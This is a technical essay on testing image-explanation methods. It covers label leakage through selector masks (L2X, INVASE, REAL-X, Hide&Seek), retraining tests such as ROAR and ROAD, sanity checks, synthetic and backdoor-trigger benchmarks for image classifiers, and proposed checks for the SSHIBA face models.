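A selector avoids a new search for every image. In L2X and INVASE, published in 2018 and 2019, the selector sees the whole image and picks some pixels. A second network, the predictor, gets only those pixels, with a fixed value such as zero in place of the others, and has to name the label. INVASE trains the two networks to maximise the average of

log(probability of the correct label) − λ × (number of pixels shown)

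L2X has no such penalty, but it fixes the number of pixels in advance.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two networks can do well on this objective by using the choice of mask as a code for the label. For example, suppose an image has four pixels. The top two are black or white at random, and the label is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. The bottom two are always grey, so they contain no information. With λ = 0.1, the possible strategies score as follows.

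| What the selector shows | Average number of pixels | Average log probability | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both top pixels | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Bottom left for label 0, bottom right for label 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Nothing for label 0, bottom right for label 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

In the second strategy, the selector infers the label from the top pixels and encodes it for the predictor in the position of a grey pixel. The predictor is always right, even though the mask marks only pixels unrelated to the label. This strategy beats the honest one because it shows fewer pixels. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution shows at most one pixel per image.

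On handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while showing its predictor a single pixel from each image, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images. The value of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well, so the choice of pixel must have conveyed the digit. Jethani and colleagues had chosen the smallest number of pixels that kept accuracy within 5% of the full model's, a rule that favours this kind of code where one exists.

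A subtler code can hide a pixel that decides which others matter. Suppose each of three pixels is randomly black or white. The label is the colour of pixel 2 if pixel 1 is white, and the colour of pixel 3 otherwise. A selector can show only the pixel that holds the label, and the predictor can repeat its colour. Pixel 1 never appears in the mask, although the label depends on it.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, call such a feature a switch. They proved that a jointly trained pair can leave it out at least as often as its most common setting occurs, without predicting any worse. If the switch has two equally common settings, the pair can leave it out at least half the time. In their tests on artificial data with such a switch, INVASE marked it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

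### Training the predictor on random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. These random masks are unrelated to the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from them. The researchers then gave EVAL-X the pixels each selector had chosen.

REAL-X, their own method, uses the same idea during training. It trains its predictor on random masks and trains the selector to choose pixels that help this predictor. In the four-pixel example, the bottom-right pixel appears alone equally often with both labels, so the predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5. The code now scores −0.69 − 0.1 = −0.79, while showing both top pixels still scores −0.2. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimisation but trains the two networks together. The table shows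 the results for handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training causes the problem, because the two differ in little else. The exact figures are less reliable. EVAL-X was trained on random masks, which show about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so it was not trained on masks as sparse as L2X's. In a separate check, though, its results were similar to those of models trained on particular subsets of features.

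Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' masks on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57.

Testing with random masks doesn't detect every mask that encodes the label in its choice of pixels. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding as a conditional dependence, in which the choice of pixels still gives information about the label once the pixels' values are known. They prove that neither EVAL-X nor the retraining test ROAR reliably ranks masks without encoding above masks with it, and propose a score that does.

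The switch example shows how EVAL-X can fail. Given only a white pixel 2, a predictor trained on random masks assigns "white" a probability of 0.75. If the selector always shows the pixel that holds the label, the average log probability is ln 0.75 = −0.29. A mask that always shows pixel 2 gets −0.56, because pixel 2 has the wrong colour a quarter of the time. The mask with a code therefore scores better than a mask of the same size without one.

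REAL-X can learn this code too if the penalty is high enough. With λ = 0.1, a mask that shows both the switch and the label pixel scores −0.2, compared with −0.39 for one that shows only the label pixel. With λ = 0.35, the scores are −0.70 and −0.64, so REAL-X leaves the switch out of the mask.

Hide&Seek trains both networks together but replaces each hidden feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution instead of a fixed value. In the four-pixel example, a hidden grey pixel would be replaced with grey, so the predictor couldn't tell which pixels the selector had chosen. On the artificial data, the median run of Hide&Seek marked the switch in every case, as REAL-X did.

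Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is impossible if each mask value is either 0 or 1 and the random draws depend on the features that remain visible. In practice, their method uses mask values between 0 and 1 and draws each feature separately. In a photograph, a pixel drawn this way can look out of place among its neighbours, which would reveal that it had been hidden. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, but those tests had only 11 features, and a predictor can compare many more neighbours in a photograph.

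### The same leak in retraining tests

Retraining tests such as ROAR have the same problem if the removed pixels differ from image to image, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong and colleagues separate this effect from the information in the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling the holes. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

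The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask's shape. The last term is what the mask could still add once the filled image is known. If the holes are obvious, this term is zero and doesn't offset the leak from the mask's shape.

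A two-pixel image that is always grey shows how much the choice of fill for hidden pixels matters. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the mask hides the right pixel for class 0 and the left pixel for class 1.

| Filling | I(C; x′ given M) | I(C; M) | I(C; M given x′) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Grey | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The retrained network can classify perfectly with black filling, even though the pixels contain no information about the class. With grey filling, both images look the same, so the network can only guess.

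The leak can also make a good explanation look bad. Rong and colleagues imagine a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good mask covers the object, so the removal test cuts it out. But the hole still shows which side the object was on, so the retrained network classifies the image correctly, and its high accuracy lowers the mask's score.

To measure the leak in practice, they computed masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with eight explanation methods. They then trained a network on the masks alone. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. When they filled the holes with one fixed colour, a small network could identify the filled pixels almost without error.

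Their remedy makes the holes harder to see by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. For example, if the direct neighbours are 6, 6, 3 and 3 and the diagonal ones are 6, 6, 0 and 0, the new value is 18/6 + 12/12 = 4 before the noise is added. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

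Rong and colleagues then ranked the eight explanation methods in several ways and computed rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removing the most or the least relevant pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
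| With or without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's rank depended almost entirely on the details of the test. With interpolation, the ranking was nearly the same with or without retraining, so Rong and colleagues dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". This cut the time needed to evaluate one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

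ROAD differs from ROAR in more than speed. Because it doesn't retrain the model, it tests which pixels the model uses rather than which ones it needs. It also fills in removed pixels by interpolating from their neighbours, so a pixel in the middle of a smooth cheek returns almost unchanged, even if the model gives it a large weight. ROAD therefore mainly tests reliance on details that the surrounding pixels can't reproduce, which may be one reason its rankings agree so well with those from retraining.

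### Why a shared mask can't leak an image's label

A relevance mask hides the same pixels in every photograph, so M is constant and contains no information about the class. I(C; M) and I(C; M | x′) are therefore both zero, and only I(C; x′ | M), the information in the pixel values, remains. In SSHIBA's retraining test, photographs of George W. Bush and Hugo Chavez have holes in the same places, so the new model can't tell the two men apart by the holes, whatever colour fills them.

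This protection depends on using the same mask for everyone. If a researcher made one mask per person from the prediction coefficients and applied each to that person's photographs, the holes would identify the person.

### Different masks with the same accuracy

A mask without a leak can still be uninformative. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) shows one photograph with 80% masked in three ways. One mask keeps an evenly spaced grid of pixels, another darkens pixels instead of removing them, and the third keeps a few connected regions. All three give similar predictive performance, but only the third shows a viewer which part of the picture the classifier had available.

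The regions come from their own method, P2P, which trains a selector and a classifier together. An existing algorithm first divides each image into about 100 patches of similar pixels, and the selector chooses among these patches. P2P minimises

−log p(y | masked image) − λ₁ log(1 − p̄), with the second term only if p̄ > τ

plus a small term that keeps the learned relations between patches in check. Here p̄ is the expected share of the pixels that the selector shows, and τ is the allowed share. With λ₁ = 10, showing 30% of the pixels when the limit is 20% costs −10 ln 0.7 = 3.6, and staying within the limit costs nothing. For a new image, P2P raises τ step by step until the classifier is confident enough, so difficult images get larger masks.

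The table gives the accuracies in per cent. COMET is the method that darkens pixels, and the inverted version darkens the pixels that COMET identifies as important.

| Dataset and share shown | Whole image | Even grid | COMET | Inverted COMET | P2P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| COCO-10, 40% | 89.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-9, 30% | 94.5 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
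| ImageNet, 50% | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 68.7 |

COMET does about equally well whichever pixels it darkens. A dark pixel still has a number that differs from its neighbours' numbers, and a network can use that difference even if a person can't see it. The even grid takes no account of what is in the image, so its accuracy can't come from a code. (On CIFAR-10 the grid is an easy test. The original photographs are only 32 pixels wide and Vandenhirtz and Vogt enlarged them to 224, so a fifth of the enlarged pixels contains nearly everything in the original.)

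High accuracy on masked images is therefore weak evidence that a mask selects the pixels that matter. The mask's location is better evidence. On COCO-10, 47% of P2P's mask lies on the object that gives the image its label, compared with 36% for COMET and 25% for a random mask.

P2P could also develop a code, because it trains its two networks together and replaces hidden patches with zeros. A hundred patches allow far more patterns than there are classes. Vandenhirtz and Vogt test whether P2P's predictions depend on its masks by adding the most important pixels to a black image and checking how soon the original prediction returns. But this test uses P2P's own classifier, which would respond to any code it had learned. It would be better to test the masks with a separate classifier trained on random sets of patches.

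REAL-X, which is built to prevent such codes, reached only 84.0% on COCO-10. Vandenhirtz and Vogt think its predictor, trained on random masks, can't adapt to the structured masks that a selector produces. Some of the jointly trained methods' advantage may also come from information in the shapes of their masks. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's experiments don't separate the two explanations.

### Masks inside the network

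Masks can also help change what a model relies on. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) masks a network's feature maps, which are grids of internal numbers that each summarise a patch of the image. At several stages, a small extra network selects which grid positions to keep. AIM then combines the remaining positions, from the last stage back to an earlier one, and classifies the image from the result.

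The training objective sums the classification losses at these stages. For the harder datasets, it also includes 6 × (r − τ)² for each stage, where r is the share of positions kept and τ is the target. Keeping half of the positions when the target is a quarter adds 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375 to the objective. The target starts at 100% and falls gradually to 25% or 35%, so the network can adapt.

Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on photographs with misleading backgrounds. In the stricter version of Waterbirds, every water bird in the training set appears in front of water and every land bird in front of land, but the test set also contains the opposite combinations. For Waterbirds, the table gives the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background. TravelingBirds also changes the backgrounds between training and testing, but the table gives its accuracy across all images. The "heat on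 bird" columns show how much of a separately computed heat map falls on the bird. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Heat on bird | TravelingBirds | Heat on bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 39.6 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| AIM back to stage 1, target 35% | 77.1 | 57.2 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| AIM back to stage 2, target 25% | 74.0 | 58.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
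| AIM back to stage 2, target 35% | 78.1 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.7 |

The large gains in accuracy are good evidence that the models with AIM depend less on the background, because the background is what changes between training and testing. The gains are measured against the plain network, so the extra layers and losses may explain part of them.

The results of Alshami and colleagues do not fully support their description of the relation between mask and prediction as "what you see causes what you get". The first version of AIM almost doubled the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without putting any more of the heat map on the bird. A mask on feature maps also hides less than it seems to, because each grid position already combines information from a wide area of the image. A position on the bird can still contain information about the water behind it.

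## How can a reading of these pictures be tested?

A face mask could look right even if the labels had no influence on it. The published readings of these masks are persuasive largely because they agree with common sense. People differ in their hair, foreheads and glasses, so a mask that is light in those places looks right.

In aligned photographs of faces, brightness usually varies more around the hairline, eyes and mouth than in the middle of a cheek. A picture of each pixel's variance should therefore look like a face even without a trained model. SSHIBA's mask tends to be light where the variance is high, so it should look like a face too, whether or not the model has learned anything about names. Printing the variance picture next to the mask is easy and shows how much of the face comes from the photographs alone.

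### Three pictures of the same relevances

A picture's appearance also depends on how the precisions are converted to grey levels. Suppose four pixels have precisions γ of 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 10. A program could display 1/γ, −log γ or −γ, each rescaled so that the least relevant pixel is black (0%) and the most relevant is white (100%).

| γ | Brightness showing 1/γ | Brightness showing −log γ | Brightness showing −γ |
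| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 77% | 97% |
| 2 | 8% | 41% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pixels rank in the same order in all three pictures, but a single pixel stands out in the first, while three look about equally relevant in the last. Extreme values make this worse, since a fifth pixel with a γ of 1,000 would lift the other four to at least 99% in the last picture.

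A cutoff can also mislead because a picture that shows only the lightest 20% of a 2,400-pixel mask will always highlight 480 pixels, even if the mask is pure noise. To judge a mask, a reader needs to know its scale, its range of values and the rule behind any cutoff.

### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't depend on whether a picture looks right. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the heat maps before and after. If the maps are similar, they don't depend on what the network learned. The researchers randomised the weights block by block from the output layer downwards, and also one layer at a time.

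The second test shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise the shuffled labels, so it fits more than 95% of the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. A map that is the same for this network as for the original cannot explain anything about how images relate to labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their effect on a class. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

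Integrated gradients gave mixed results, depending on how the map was displayed. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many blocks, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero almost at once if they kept them. The outline remains because the method multiplies a gradient-like quantity by the pixel's own value. For a white digit on a black background coded as 0, the product is 0 everywhere outside the digit, so even random weights produce a map in the shape of the digit.

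Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, produces pictures much like some of the heat maps. A viewer who sees the outline of the right object may think it confirms what they already believed about the model.

We would learn little about SSHIBA by randomising the weights, because the mask comes directly from the loadings and random loadings would give a random mask. Shuffling the labels is more useful, since we don't yet know how much they influence the mask.

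### What does failing the test show?

Later work accepts that a map should depend on the model but disputes how much these tests reveal. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can make a good method fail these tests. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same.

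To separate the two, they designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. One task paired small photographs from two groups of classes, for example an espresso with a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. The trained network was about 77% accurate. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, its maps highlighted only the espresso, while maps from networks not trained on this task highlighted both photographs, so both methods depended on the model after all.

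The argument is even stronger for aligned faces, because every image has one face in the same position. The pixels that distinguish seven people may be much the same as those that vary for other reasons. If so, shuffling the labels could leave the mask nearly unchanged even if the model had learned the names well.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One of its measures of similarity, SSIM, includes the factor

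(2 × covariance + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is almost 0, which counts as a nearly perfect result. A noisy method can therefore beat an accurate one.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks whose layers pass a copy of their input forward, such as ResNet-34, even the class scores stay correlated with the original scores after a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues instead covered image regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the prediction,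 guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a guide to reporting such explanations, treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. That seems right for the face masks too. If shuffling the names leaves a mask unchanged, nobody should read names from it, but even a mask that changes might not show which pixels the model uses.

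### Do heat maps help people find errors?

Some user studies measure only people's opinions of the pictures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps from three versions of a classifier. They scored each map on five-point scales for whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. High ratings would show that the students found the maps convincing, but a map can be convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

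A more informative test is whether people can predict what the model will do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants studied images with the classifier's answers and then tried to predict its answers. One group also saw explanations, a second saw none, and a third saw maps of visually conspicuous areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. One task used a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf images, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its answers badly.

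The group with the irrelevant maps did worse than the group with no maps. A misleading picture can therefore be worse than no picture, and paying extra attention to the images doesn't make up for it. The face masks should be read with care for this reason, because a mask that mostly reflects pixel variance would mislead in a similar way to the irrelevant maps.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, classify less accurately. Those studies measured how well people and AI performed together, so the harm could come from misplaced trust rather than from misunderstanding the model. The review also describes a comparison of three heat-map methods on ImageNet, in which the best method depended on whether the methods were judged by people's ratings, people's performance on tasks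 or automatic scores.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) comes closest to testing practical error detection. The saliency maps changed when the chest X-ray classifiers moved to a new hospital, but they didn't identify the classifiers' errors. For one type of network, the relation between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals. The study also cites a randomised experiment with clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

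Part of the reason is arithmetic. In many networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of several feature maps. The usual heat map for such a network, a class activation map, applies the same weights to the same feature maps at each position. The average of the heat map is therefore the class score, apart from a constant. For example, if a map has only two positions, with values of 3 and 1, the score is 2. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, but it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

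The same is true of SSHIBA. If we multiply each prediction coefficient by the pixel's deviation from its average, the values in the resulting picture add up exactly to the label score, apart from the constant c. The picture could explain why the model chose "Hugo Chavez", but it is not independent evidence that the man in the photograph is Chavez.

### Images with a known answer

As the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* stresses, there is no known correct explanation to compare a real photograph's map with. Researchers can get around this by making images in which they have placed the signal themselves. In their 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues reused the 8-by-8 layout of Haufe and colleagues' simulation and generated images as

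x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here y is the label, −1 or 1, and a is the signal's pattern, with a blob in each left corner. The random disturbance ρ has a pattern d with a blob in each upper corner, and η is noise. The three λ set the strengths of the signal, the disturbance and the noise. The pixels in the upper right are suppressors because they contain the disturbance but not the signal.

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, varied the signal strength, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. They scored each map by its AUC, which here is the probability that a random signal pixel has a higher value than a random non-signal pixel.

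With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfect, but many of the maps were not. LIME and two methods based on shuffling pixel values scored only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and methods based on patterns scored close to 1. Some methods gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, more importance than the lower left corner, which contains only signal and noise.

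The patterns score well partly because the benchmark counts a pixel as correct if it is associated with the label, which is exactly what a pattern measures. A method that perfectly reported which pixels the classifier used would lose points for including the suppressors. Wilming and colleagues doubt that solutions for this linear case carry over to non-linear problems, and recommend simulations with realistic data from the field being studied.

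A mask can score well on this scale and still be seriously wrong. Suppose each blob covers 8 pixels and a SSHIBA mask reflects only the signal and a stronger disturbance. The mask would be lightest in the upper left, then in the upper right, then in the lower left, and dark elsewhere. The 16 signal pixels would be lighter than the 48 others in 704 of the 768 possible pairs, a score of 0.92, but half of the mask's 16 lightest pixels would be unrelated to the label.

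### From linear images to artificial lesions

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to problems where a pixel's role changes from image to image. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model that imitates the network near one image. It then measures how each pixel varies with the linear model's output, giving more weight to training images close to that image.

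Their small example has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is 1 if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign and −1 otherwise, so x₃ is a suppressor. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its gradients with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 2 and 1, so a gradient map would assign the suppressor as much importance as x₁. The covariance between x₃ and the linear model's output is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is 0, so PatternLocal assigns the suppressor no importance.

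The cancellation is exact if all training examples count equally. If only examples very close to the chosen point count, the three features vary almost independently among them, and the method again assigns credit to the suppressor. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features are related.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels containing small block shapes, either in fixed positions or moved and rotated. In half of the settings, they smoothed the background noise so that neighbouring pixels could act as suppressors. One score was the share of importance that fell outside the true shape. Another was how far the importance would have to move to match the shape, which penalised importance less if it fell close to the shape than if it fell far away.

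PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and the noise was smooth, it did no better than two edge detectors, and sometimes worse. The block shapes had sharp edges, which made them easy to find without a model. On a second set of 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, the example maps from PatternLocal matched the lesions better than those from the edge detectors, which failed where the lesions had no clear edges.

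These results apply most directly to images with a standard layout. Gjølbye and colleagues say that their method needs representative training images that line up with one another, as medical scans often do. Aligned faces meet that condition better than ordinary photographs do. But the researchers also tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the correct map. Nobody can do that for real faces, because their correct map is unknown, so the method might do worse on them than in the benchmark.

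### Hiding a trigger in a classifier

Another way to know what a model relies on is to train it to rely on a chosen feature. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add a trigger, such as a faint watermark, to some training images and change the labels of those images to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigns that class to up to 100% of images with the trigger. Because the trigger causes the wrong answer, a good map of that answer should highlight the trigger.

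To score a map, they replace its highest-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean image and check whether the wrong answer goes away. They also measure how much of the trigger the map found and how far the class scores returned to normal. For example, if the chosen class scores 2 on the clean image, 10 with the trigger and 4 after the replacement, the remaining effect is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 25%.

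Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet, on small photographs of objects, and on photographs of traffic signs. Methods that work on single pixels, such as gradients and integrated gradients, generally did better than coarser ones such as Grad-CAM. All nine were better at removing the false class than at restoring the true one. A more visible trigger was not easier to find.

Display choices also affected these results. When Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, gradient methods found the trigger better on all three datasets, while Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on a processing step that many readers would consider cosmetic.

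Even with a planted trigger, we can't be certain which pixels the classifier relies on, because it may have learned to respond to only part of the trigger. A map that highlights only that part would be correct but would lose points for missing the rest. A planted trigger is also an unusually reliable cue, so a method that finds it may still miss the weaker cues in real photographs.

### A watermark that means nothing

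The trigger benchmark lacks an important control because it doesn't test whether the maps would also highlight a trigger unrelated to the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the training data: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermarks.

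The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 when the test images had the same link between watermark and animal, and 0.79 when the watermark appeared at random. Networks trained with random watermarks scored about 0.89 in both cases. If heat maps reflected what the networks had learned, the maps should have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for the first group of networks.

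All five methods gave the pixels under a watermark roughly twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been informative or random during training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, while the difference in training explained only 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to conspicuous structures in the test image. Some of the importance given to watermarks may be correct, since even networks trained without watermarks scored slightly lower when they appeared (0.87 instead of 0.90 with random watermarks). But a further experiment supports the conclusion. When Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers, the networks were as accurate as before and the images looked no different. Two of the five methods now gave watermarked areas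 less importance than before the watermark was added, and a third did so in two of the three versions.

Multiplying the map by the pixel values probably explains much of this, because a bright watermark has large values in the usual coding and small ones in the reversed coding. SSHIBA and KSSHIBA don't have this problem. Reversing the coding changes the sign of SSHIBA's pixel loadings but not their squares, and it leaves the squared differences in KSSHIBA's kernel unchanged. Their masks could still highlight a meaningless watermark simply because it varies from one photograph to the next.

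### Four checks for the face models

Both face models are small enough to test directly. The table lists four checks and the senses of "relies on" that each one concerns. None of them measures need, because measuring it requires retraining on selected pixels.

| Check | Sense | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refit with shuffled labels | Representation | Whether the mask reflects anything beyond the structure of the photographs |
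| Display the prediction coefficients | Use | Which pixels change the score for each label |
| Alter a region in held-out photographs | Use | How much realistic changes there affect the prediction |
| Add a patch that predicts one label | Information | Whether the pictures distinguish an informative feature from an uninformative one |

**Shuffled labels.** For the naming model, we would shuffle the seven names among the training photographs, refit the model and compare the new mask with the original. For the attribute model, we should keep each photograph's 73 attributes together when shuffling, to preserve the relations between them. The comparison should use ranks, because the overall scale of γ is nearly arbitrary.

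The mask would also change a little between two runs with the correct names, so those runs provide the baseline. Suppose the rank correlation between their masks is 0.95. If masks made with correct and shuffled names also correlate at about 0.95, the names have no visible influence, and the mask shows only what the model represents. If they correlate at 0.7, the names affect the mask, and the difference between the masks shows where.

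A small effect wouldn't mean that the model had failed to learn the names, because it could store them in the label loadings, which the mask doesn't show. One could also show people several masks without saying which came from shuffled names. If they interpret both kinds the same way, their interpretation doesn't come from the names.

**Prediction coefficients.** The next check is to replace the mask with pictures of the prediction coefficients, each scaled by its pixel's standard deviation, with one picture for each attribute or each of the 21 pairs of people. All the pictures should share one colour scale, with different colours for positive and negative values and a neutral colour at zero, so that readers can see the signs and weak effects don't look as strong as large ones.

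If the mask is light on the forehead but the coefficients there are close to zero, the claim that the model uses foreheads to identify people is wrong. If the coefficients are large, printing each pixel's covariance with the label next to its coefficient would help show whether the forehead is a suppressor.

KSSHIBA has no single set of pixel coefficients, because the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the photograph. We could compute each pixel's slope for every held-out photograph and average the absolute values. That average would be a better guide than λ to how much the model uses each pixel, although it would hide differences between photographs.

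**Altered regions.** The third check is to change part of a photograph the model hasn't seen and record whether the predicted name changes. It is especially useful for KSSHIBA, whose slopes describe only small changes. For SSHIBA, the change in a score is the sum of each pixel's change times its coefficient, so the check mainly shows how much effect those coefficients have in realistic photographs.

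The result of a test can depend on how the pixels are changed. If a region has 100 pixels, half with a coefficient of 0.02 and half with −0.02, brightening them all by 10 leaves the score unchanged, but brightening the first half by 10 and darkening the second half by 10 raises it by 20. Someone who tried only the uniform change would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the region.

A better test of the claim that mouths are irrelevant would be to swap mouths between photographs. A swap between two photographs of the same person shows how much expression, lighting and visible seams change the prediction. A swap between different people also changes whose mouth it is. If 4% of the predicted names change after the first kind of swap and 5% after the second, the model makes little use of the identity in a mouth. If the second figure is 20%, the dark mouths in the mask are misleading. Swapping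 foreheads and other regions of equal size in the same way would show whether the light areas matter more.

**A planted patch.** The last check adds a small square, say 4 by 4 pixels, to one corner of some training photographs. Following Clark and colleagues, we need two versions of the training set. In the first, the square appears on 80% of the photographs of George W. Bush and 20% of the others, so about 45% of all photographs have it. In the second, it appears on 45% of each person's photographs.

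The square's pixels then have the same variance in both versions, but their correlation with the name "Bush" is about 0.59 in the first and zero in the second. Before looking at any pictures, we should confirm that the first model learned this connection. We can do this by adding the square to held-out photographs of other people and counting how many the model now labels "Bush". If few or no labels change, the square is a poor test, because the model may not rely on it.

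SSHIBA's equations suggest that the squared loadings should be about the same in both versions, because the 16 pixels brighten and darken together and the model can explain them with one factor. The mask would then be equally light at the square whether or not the square predicted the name, and the latent image would show the square in both cases. The label loading for Bush should differ between versions. If the square is bright and the factor's sign is chosen to match, this loading should be clearly positive in the first version and close to zero in the second. The prediction coefficients should differ in a similar way.

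If an experiment confirmed this, it would show that the mask and latent images can reveal that a feature is present but not whether it is informative about a label. Repeating the check with weaker links, such as 70% against 30% and then 60% against 40%, would show how strong a link must be to show up in the label loadings and coefficients.
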